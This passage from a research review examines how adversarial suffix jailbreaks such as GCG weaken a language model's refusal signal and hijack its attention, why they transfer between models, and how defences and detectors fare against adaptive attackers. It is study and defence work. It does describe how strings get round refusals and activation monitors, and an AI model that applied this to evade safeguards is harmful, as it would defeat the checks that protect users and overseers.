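Ball and colleagues, who produced 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, looked for predictors in the residual stream instead. Let $u$ be the refusal direction, with length one, $x_i$ the activation for request $i$ alone, and $x_{ij}$ the activation after adding suffix $j$. Leaving aside details of scaling, their three quantities are:

$$c_i = x_i \cdot u$$

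$$d_{ij} = (x_i - x_{ij}) \cdot u$$

$$o_{ij} = \lVert x_{ij} - x_i + d_{ij}\,u \rVert$$

The refusal connectivity $c_i$ is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix. The suffix push $d_{ij}$ is how far the suffix moves the activation against that direction, and the orthogonal shift $o_{ij}$ is how far it moves the activation at right angles to it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where a string moved the activation from $(4, 3)$ to $(4, -2)$, the refusal connectivity was 4.8, the suffix push was 4 and the orthogonal shift was 3.

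Ball and colleagues tried every suffix on the 99 requests for which they had not optimised it, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. They then fitted a logistic regression for the probability $p_{ij}$ that suffix $j$ jailbreaks request $i$:

$$\ln \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_i + \beta_2 d_{ij} + \beta_3 o_{ij} + \dots + r_i + t_j$$

The dots stand for products of the three quantities, which had mostly small effects. The terms $r_i$ and $t_j$ allow some requests to be easier, and some suffixes stronger, for reasons that the three quantities don't capture. Ball and colleagues put all three on a common scale, so each coefficient gives the effect of an increase of one standard deviation. The table compares models that use one quantity alone with models that use all three:

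| Coefficient | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, alone | 0.31 | −1.54 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Connectivity, with the others | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Push, with the others | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift, with the others | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

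(The four connectivity values between −0.18 and 0.31 are not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

Push has a large positive effect on jailbreak success in every model. On Qwen, an average suffix has about a 3% chance of jailbreaking an average request, and a push one standard deviation above average raises this to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises the chance only from about 0.14% to 0.41%.

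The strength of a request's refusal signal (its connectivity) predicts jailbreak success by itself only on Vicuna. Once the regression accounts for push, or how much the suffix weakens that signal, requests with a stronger signal are harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. Connectivity and push probably partly cancel when connectivity is the only predictor, because a stronger signal leaves more for a suffix to remove and so these requests also tend to get a larger push.

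The three quantities and their products explain 69% of the variation in success on Qwen, 59% on Llama 2 and 50% on Vicuna, but only 19% on Llama 3.2, where most of what makes a suffix or a request unusual is still unknown.

### Similar requests

Ball and colleagues found that the similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix optimised for one would work on the other. When they measured similarity from the model's own activations and added it to the regression, its coefficients were 0.25 on Qwen and Llama 3.2, 0.62 on Llama 2 and −0.05 on Vicuna, compared with 1.03 to 3.62 for push.

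This fits the refusal-signal view because requests about quite different subjects activate much the same refusal direction, so a suffix that weakens it for one request should often weaken it for others. It also fits the attention view, because the final template tokens are the same for every request. If a suffix worked mainly by carrying content about its original subject, similarity of meaning between requests should have mattered more.

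### From correlation to cause

These regressions show correlations, but Ball and colleagues also tried an intervention. They reworded each request in ten ways and found that versions with a weaker refusal signal were easier to jailbreak, though the correlation between the change in signal and the change in success was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Some of the rewordings placed the request in a hypothetical setting, which might make a model more compliant for other reasons, so even this small effect may not come from the refusal signal.

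Better evidence that push matters comes from the earlier experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which attacks mostly failed when the refusal component could not change. (Attackers have also used measures of hijacking and push to guide their searches, with some success.)

### Are hijacking and push the same thing?

Hijacking strength and push might measure the two stages of the combined account, in which the suffix hijacks attention and thereby lowers the refusal signal. If so, suffixes that hijack attention strongly should usually have a large push.

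A suffix's dominance score doesn't have to match how strongly it suppresses refusal. A suffix with a high score can still leave the refusal signal intact, and one with a modest share of the output could weaken that signal a lot if its contribution pointed directly against refusal.

Ben-Tov and colleagues replaced the total attention output in the dominance score with a fixed direction, which they got by comparing successful and failed attacks on the same requests. The suffix's contribution along this direction also correlated with universality, so the direction of the contribution seems to matter as well as its size. But they didn't show that the fixed direction matches the refusal direction, and they leave open how hijacking relates to previously found directions.

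Predictive accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between the accounts. Ball and colleagues measured push on the same combination of request and suffix whose outcome they were predicting, and push is causally close to that outcome, since losing the refusal signal is often enough to make a model comply. Hijacking strength is averaged over a few requests and concerns an earlier step in the process, so we would expect it to predict less well even if hijacking caused the push.

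A direct test would measure hijacking strength and push for the same suffixes on the same model. If hijacking strength stopped predicting success once the regression included push, hijacking would probably work through the refusal signal. If it still predicted success, hijacking would have some other effect too, perhaps on information about the request that the refusal direction doesn't capture. Neither study ran this test, and they had no models in common.

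### What the sideways shift means for a single refusal direction

The shift at right angles to the refusal direction predicts success on its own on all four models, and strongly on Llama 2. That shift shouldn't matter much if refusal depended on just one direction.

Sideways movement seems to predict success mostly because a suffix that moves the activation a long way sideways also tends to push it against refusal. When the regression includes push, the coefficient on sideways movement becomes small on Qwen and negative on Llama 2 and Vicuna. These results fit the single-direction account fairly well.

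But the sideways shift combines movement in thousands of dimensions into one length. Suppose two suffixes each move the activation 3 units at right angles to $u$, one along a second refusal direction and the other along a direction unrelated to refusal. Their sideways shifts are equal, but only the first suffix weakens refusal further. If most sideways movement is irrelevant or disrupts the answer, the overall coefficient could be small or negative even though some of the movement helps the attack.

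So the mixed coefficients don't rule out the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, or a role for the harmfulness direction. To test those possibilities, researchers would need to split the sideways shift into movement along each known direction and see which parts predict jailbreak success.

### Why text can transfer when internal changes do not

A refusal direction is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the model, so it's not obvious why a string that shifts one model's activations should have the same effect on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains this with two simplified models that behave identically but store information differently.

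The first model turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second stores $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ instead, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix such as a rotation, and outputs the dot product of that vector with $Q^{T}w$. The two changes cancel, so the outputs are always equal, and any string that works on one model also works on the other.

An attacker who adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal representation gets a different result. The first model's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the most effective attack of its size on the first model, the average size of its effect on the second, relative to the first, is about

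$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions this is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way.

Real language models broadly follow this pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained jailbreaks made of vectors instead of words, and found that they almost never transferred between independently developed models. But they did transfer among 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning. The average cosine between two versions' activations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. (The vector attacks varied a lot between runs, which limits how much the failures show.)

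They also optimised text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, which can process images as well as text, and tested the suffixes on 14 other models without images. Success ranged from 0% to 100%. There was some sign that suffixes transferred better between models built on the same language model, but almost none that sharing an image component mattered. Some successful answers did not resemble the affirmative text that the search had targeted, which suggests that these suffixes did more than make the model say "Sure".

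### Do similar models share vulnerabilities?

Gupta and colleagues' argument shows that adversarial text can transfer between models whose activations don't match, as long as the models behave alike. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that internal similarity also matters. Across 20 open models and 33 jailbreak methods, transfer was more common when two models represented harmless prompts similarly and when the jailbreak was strong on the original model.

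The two results can both be right, because there is more than one way to compare representations. If one model's activations are a rotated copy of another's, the cosine between them can be close to zero even though both models place the same requests close together and the same requests far apart. Gupta and colleagues found that some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that ignores rotation, despite cosines below 0.05.

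*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that refusal directions can match in this way. The researchers fitted a rotation from one model's activations to another's, applied it to the first model's refusal direction, and used the result to steer refusal in the second model. They allowed only rotations because a more flexible map might have constructed a refusal direction that the models did not share. If models organise refusal in the same way up to a rotation, a string that weakens refusal in one is more likely to weaken it in another. The study didn't test whether adversarial strings transfer better between models whose refusal directions match.

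*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* goes beyond correlation by making models more alike. The researchers trained one model on another's answers to harmless instructions and on its own refusals of harmful ones. For one pair, internal similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that worked on the trained model then worked more often on the model it had imitated. This is good evidence that making models more alike increases transfer, but it doesn't show that the internal similarity was responsible. A model that learns from another's answers also comes to behave more like it, and by Gupta and colleagues' argument, similar behaviour could be enough.

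Behaviour alone seems to be informative about which models are susceptible to jailbreaks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) finds that comparing models by how they behave helps predict this, especially in combination with a standard statistical predictor.

In the study of 33 jailbreak methods, role-play personas transferred far more often than requests written in cipher. The researchers suggest that natural language uses representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. By that reasoning, an unreadable string should transfer well if it activates features that ordinary text also activates, and badly if it depends on how one model processes rare tokens. This could explain why transfer is inconsistent, but nobody has compared the features of strings that transfer with those of strings that don't.

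Suffixes can fail to transfer even between models that share an architecture. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes optimised on a base model never worked on a version of the same model with a small set of extra trained weights, and suffixes optimised on the adapted version rarely worked on the base model. The researchers had trained the extra weights as a defence, so ordinary fine-tuning may not have the same effect.

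Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. For suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and used on Qwen, a larger push again predicted success (coefficient 1.34), and stronger refusal connectivity predicted failure. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that the regression showed no significant effects. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry. The strength of the suffixes and how easily the target model's refusals give way must partly explain it.

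## Do defences and tests on other models bear the explanations out?

If an explanation of these jailbreaks is correct, interfering with the proposed cause should stop the attack and leave ordinary answers mostly unchanged. Researchers have built several defences on this idea, and each one tests the explanation behind it.

A successful defence supports an explanation without proving it. A filter that rejects unreadable text can stop GCG strings whatever they do inside the model. GCG also fits each string closely to one model's exact weights, so a disturbance unrelated to the real mechanism might still break the string. Letting the attacker search again with the defence in place is a harder test. If the new search fails, the defence has probably blocked something the attack needs.

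### Damping the strongest attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues based a defence on the attention explanation. They took all the vectors that attention carries from the user's message to the final template tokens, picked the 1% with the largest attention weights, and shrank them to a tenth of their size. The method doesn't require identifying which tokens belong to the adversarial string, so it can run on every prompt.

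They tested it on about 1,500 GCG prompts. To measure how much it impaired ordinary use, they ran AlpacaEval, which rates answers to everyday instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | GCG success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

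(The 60% starting rates reflect the choice of prompts, not how often GCG suffixes usually work.)

Attack success fell by 84% in Gemma, 73% in Qwen and 61% in Llama, while scores on the ordinary tests dropped by at most 2.2 points. These results support the prediction well, though least strongly in Llama, the largest model. The related defence in *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, damping attention sinks, reduced attack success by up to 84%.

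The result also helps with a problem that attention knockout left unresolved. This damping is equivalent to lowering the attention weights after softmax, so the request's weight stays the same instead of rising.

In the earlier worked example, the string took 90% of a head's attention and cut the request's contribution to the refusal signal from 1.83 units to 0.18. If the string only took attention from the request, shrinking the string's vectors would leave the signal at 0.18, and the attack should still work. If the string also contributed −0.90 of its own, shrinking that to −0.09 would raise the total from −0.72 to 0.09. Most of the real attacks failed, which suggests that the string's own contribution also matters.

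That inference does not necessarily follow, because models rescale the residual stream. Shrinking a large contribution from the string therefore makes everything else relatively larger, including what remains of the request's signal. Some of the damped vectors may also have come from the request.

The strings in this test came from searches on undefended models, so an attacker who searched against the damped model might do better. For the same reason, the results can't be compared fairly with those for the recovery training by Qi and colleagues, which was tested against GCG searches that could adapt to the retrained model.

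### Strengthening the refusal signal

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* describes a defence from September 2026 that acts on the refusal signal. A small classifier reads the model's activations on each prompt. If it detects harm, software adds the refusal direction to the output of several attention layers for the whole answer:

$$y' = y + \alpha u$$

Here $y$ is a layer's attention output, $u$ is the refusal direction for that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researchers call this a gate because it has no effect on the model unless the classifier fires.

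They tried it on Mistral 7B with GCG strings for 100 harmful requests, then repeated the search with an attacker who knew the refusal direction, the layers and the strength. They evaluated the answers with Google's ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier.

| Attacker | Judge | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know of the gate | Llama Guard 3 | 41.0% | 18.0% |
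| Does not know of the gate | ShieldGemma | 16.0% | 5.0% |
| Knows of the gate | Llama Guard 3 | 42.0% | 44.0% |
| Knows of the gate | ShieldGemma | 16.0% | 12.0% |

The gate more than halved the uninformed attacker's success rate. With or without it, Mistral refused 11.0% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. By the paper's own account, this test is weak, because the classifier's training included requests of this kind as examples of what to ignore. A simpler rule, which returns a fixed refusal whenever the classifier fires, protects the model as well as the gate does.

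The drop from 41.0% to 18.0% is weak evidence of how GCG strings work. A strong enough push along the refusal direction might defeat any attack, including one that did not affect the refusal signal. The restoration test by Yu and colleagues is better evidence because it returned the signal only to its ordinary level.

The gate gave no protection against the informed attacker when Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. The researchers say this is because answers that open with agreement mislead the judge, and they trust ShieldGemma more. They may be right, but they also use Llama Guard 3 to report the gate's original success. Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of the answers they compared, although those answers came from a different model. Even by ShieldGemma's count, the gate's benefit shrank from 11 percentage points to 4.

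The failure was mainly in the classifier. The new strings lowered its scores, so the gate added the refusal direction at fewer layers. When the researchers added the direction on every prompt, ShieldGemma labelled only 5.0% of the attacks successful, even though the attacker had searched for strings against that same version of the model. Across three runs combined, the rate was 2.3%.

This result is more informative than the gate's headline figure because the search could have found any route to a harmful answer, including one that bypassed the refusal signal, and it rarely found one. However, the steered model also refused 69% of the harmless requests, so steering could have blocked a route that exists in the normal model.

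The defence also works only for short answers. The main tests stopped after 64 tokens. At that length, the gate reduced the success rate of one readable jailbreak template on Falcon-Mamba 7B, a model without attention, from 98.0% to 5.0%. At 256 tokens, the success rate with the gate was 17.5%, and only about a tenth of the answers were coherent.

The refusal-signal view predicts that a model trained to refuse even when the signal is missing will be more robust to attacks. This prediction can be tested without steering the model during use. In 2024, Yu and colleagues proposed refusal feature adversarial training, which removes the refusal direction during fine-tuning to simulate an attack and teaches the model to refuse anyway. They reported that it made three models more robust to a range of attacks.

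### Detectors that read internal signals

A detector can show that a signal is still there for software to read, but it can't show what causes the jailbreak because it doesn't interfere with the attack.

Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard, which flagged nearly all the successful suffix attacks. They report that across several kinds of jailbreak it performed comparably to or better than Llama Guard 3, a model trained for the purpose.

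Llama Guard 3 reads only the text, not the attacked model's activations. In a suffix attack, the harmful request stays in plain English, so a good detector should find it using either text or activations. High detection rates are therefore compatible with almost any explanation of how the suffix works. They should also be weighed against false alarms, which were frequent with the Llama 2 version of the score.

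Yin and colleagues built a detector from the attention heads whose contribution to refusal survives an attack. The detector needs no training, and they report that it is competitive with other detectors on a mixture of attacks and holds up well under adversarial pressure. This supports their claim that attacks leave some safety-related activity in place, but doesn't establish what that activity represents.

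### Where in the prompt to look

Because a suffix leaves the vectors at the request's tokens unchanged, it should struggle to fool a detector that gives those tokens enough weight.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* tested this on Falcon-Mamba. An initial detector based its decision on the prompt's average activations. The researchers searched for a suffix that would lower its score, and it went from flagging every harmful prompt to flagging none. They then scored each token separately and combined the scores $s_t$ so that tokens with high harm scores count most:

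$$s = \sum_t w_t\, s_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_k e^{\tau s_k}}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose a request has two tokens with scores of 10 and 2, and a suffix adds four tokens with scores of −9. The plain average falls from 6 to −4. With $\tau = 1$, the weighted score stays at almost exactly 10, because the suffix tokens get practically no weight.

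The real detector behaved the same way. Its median score was 46.0 on ordinary harmful prompts and 45.7 with the suffix, and a further search aimed at the weighted score itself also failed. Recalibrating the threshold of the average-based detector would have caught the suffix too. The result confirms a prediction about suffixes but does not extend to prefixes, which might lower the highest scores directly.

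### Unusual patterns across layers

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-examined JBShield, a detector that flags a prompt when two internal signals are both high, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking. The original JBShield paper had reported no successful GCG attacks in some settings, but the detector failed against strings that an attacker had optimised to evade it.

Derya and Sunar then compared the model's activations with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gave 15 readings per prompt. Under their attack, the readings formed combinations that neither harmless requests nor plain harmful ones produce. They built a replacement detector on this, using the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a set of readings $z$ is:

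$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z - \mu)}$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average of the readings on the calibration prompts, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the readings vary and how closely they move together.

Suppose there are only two readings and they normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of about 1.0. A prompt one standard deviation above average on one and one below on the other has a distance of about 4.5, because the combination is unusual even though neither reading is unusual by itself.

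The detector needs no jailbreak examples for calibration. Its AUROC against the attack that had defeated JBShield was 0.99, meaning it would rank a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random ordinary one 99% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the new detector succeeded 7% of the time, using 13 times as much compute.

Derya and Sunar had expected such an attacker to struggle, because the string has to both suppress the refusal signal to get an answer and keep the 15 readings looking normal to avoid detection. The low success rate fits the view that attacks depend on suppressing that signal. But their first attack aimed to lower the refusal signal, which ordinary GCG doesn't do, so ordinary GCG strings may produce less unusual combinations of readings. They also note that earlier detectors of this kind, including some that used the same distance measure, failed against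 attacks designed to evade them.

### Do different jailbreaks share a weakness?

If different kinds of jailbreak share a cause, a defence aimed at one should help against others. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026, first released in 2024) reports that a vector extracted from one class of jailbreak could weaken attacks from quite different classes. The researchers suggest that these classes share a mechanism, and found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the model's perception of harm.

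That last finding seems to contradict the evidence that a model can still represent a request as harmful when it complies. The disagreement may come partly from how harmfulness is measured. Zhao and colleagues, who find mainly a refusal signal at the final token of the prompt, list this work among studies that measure harmfulness there.

In the gate experiments, strengthening the refusal direction on Mistral 7B reduced the success rate of a readable template from 96.0% to 15.0%, but fictional framing fell only from 96.5% to 81.5%, and role-play rose from 63.5% to 78.0%. If every jailbreak worked by weakening one refusal direction, strengthening that direction should have helped against all of them.

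### Models without attention

Adversarial strings cannot hijack attention in a model that has none. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state of fixed size. In simplified form, each token updates the state like this:

$$h_t = a_t\, h_{t-1} + b_t\, x_t$$

The current token determines $a_t$, the share of the old state to keep, and $b_t$, how much of its own input $x_t$ to add.

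*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* found a refusal direction in this kind of model too. The researchers used their rotation method to carry the refusal direction of Llama 3.1 8B into three other models, and removed it there. The table shows how often the models then answered harmful requests, with no jailbreak involved:

| Model | Nothing removed | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
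|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B (state-space) | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 7B (recurrent) | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2 7B (hybrid), state-space layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2 7B (hybrid), attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing a random direction from RWKV-6 also had a large effect, which seems to cast doubt on the result for that model. But when people rated a small sample of its answers, they judged 60.7% harmful with the refusal direction removed and only 5.9% with the random direction removed. In the hybrid model, removal had a much larger effect in the state-space layers than in the attention layers, perhaps because the model has 68 state-space layers and only 13 attention layers.

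Adversarial strings also work on Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention layers. GCG suffixes raised the share of requests that got harmful answers only from 10.5% to 22.0%, but a suffix found by a gradient-free search raised it to 97.5%. Adversarial strings in general therefore don't require attention hijacking, though it may still explain how suffixes work in transformers. The refusal-signal explanation extends more easily to attention-free models, since strengthening the signal in Falcon-Mamba reduced the success rate of GCG suffixes from 22.0% to 6.0%.

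A string might still displace the request in a state-space model. If each of 20 string tokens keeps 95% of the old state, about 36% of the request's contribution remains, but if each keeps 80%, only about 1% does. A search could favour tokens that clear the state, much as it might favour tokens with high attention scores in a transformer. The gate experiments did not measure this, so it remains a guess that the two architectures could share this weakness.

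### The size and age of the models

Most of the experiments on the mechanism of unreadable strings used small models from 2023 and 2024:

| Evidence | Models | Release years |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal and attention under one suffix | Qwen 1.8B Chat | 2023 |
| Knockout and patching of suffix attacks | Gemma 2 2B | 2024 |
| Damping of hijacking | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 |
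| Harmfulness and refusal scores under suffixes | Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B, Llama 3 8B | 2023–2024 |
| Suffix push and universality | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 13B | 2023–2024 |
| Strengthened refusal signal under GCG | Mistral 7B, Falcon-Mamba 7B | 2023–2024 |

The largest model in these tests has 13 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal with a single direction in a 72-billion-parameter model, but they didn't show that an adversarial string would act on the refusal signal in the same way at that size.

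Researchers need successful attacks to study, so they tend to choose vulnerable models, and the mechanism is best documented in the models that are easiest to attack. The GCG search that had a 41.0% success rate on Mistral 7B managed 6.7% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, so the researchers tested their gate against GCG on Mistral but not on the other two. Eddoubi and colleagues reached 45% with suffixes on Qwen 2.5 7B, using a different search budget and judge, so a low success rate in one study does not mean that a model is immune.

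### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a chain of thought between the final template tokens and the answer, which challenges two of the explanations. Under the first-words view, safety training governs the opening of the answer, but a reasoning model may produce hundreds of tokens before the answer starts. If the adversarial string weakens the refusal signal only at the template tokens, the model can rebuild the signal by rereading the request as it reasons.

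Reasoning could also preserve the attack. If the string leads the model to write early on that the request is acceptable, that statement can influence every later token. The string would then need to affect only the start of the reasoning, much as a prefill affects the start of an answer.

The experiments on Qwen3 models don't distinguish between these possibilities, because Winninger tested no adversarial strings and *From Stories to Features* measured the effect of GCG suffixes only before the model had generated anything. Tracking the refusal signal through the chain of thought, with and without an adversarial string, would show whether it recovers.

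### From open models to deployed systems

Evidence on commercial systems comes from attacks, not measurements of mechanism. Zou and colleagues reported that some of their strings transferred to commercial chatbots. A year later, *AttnGCG* (2024) found that its strings transferred well to models released before late January 2024 but poorly to the newest ones at the time, including Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, which are now more than two years old.

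Poor transfer could mean that newer models no longer have the weakness, or that they still have it but strings found on small open models no longer trigger it. A company's separate filters could also block a string that would have worked on the model alone. Outside testers can't distinguish these possibilities, which have different implications for someone who steals the weights or gets past the filters.

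Developers can run the internal tests on their own models, and some have begun to use related tools. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* cites a 2026 detector for Google's Gemini that reads the model's activations and keeps the highest score of any token, so that a long harmless passage cannot hide a short harmful one. With the same access, a developer could measure whether an optimised string still lowers the refusal signal in a current model, even when the model goes on to refuse.
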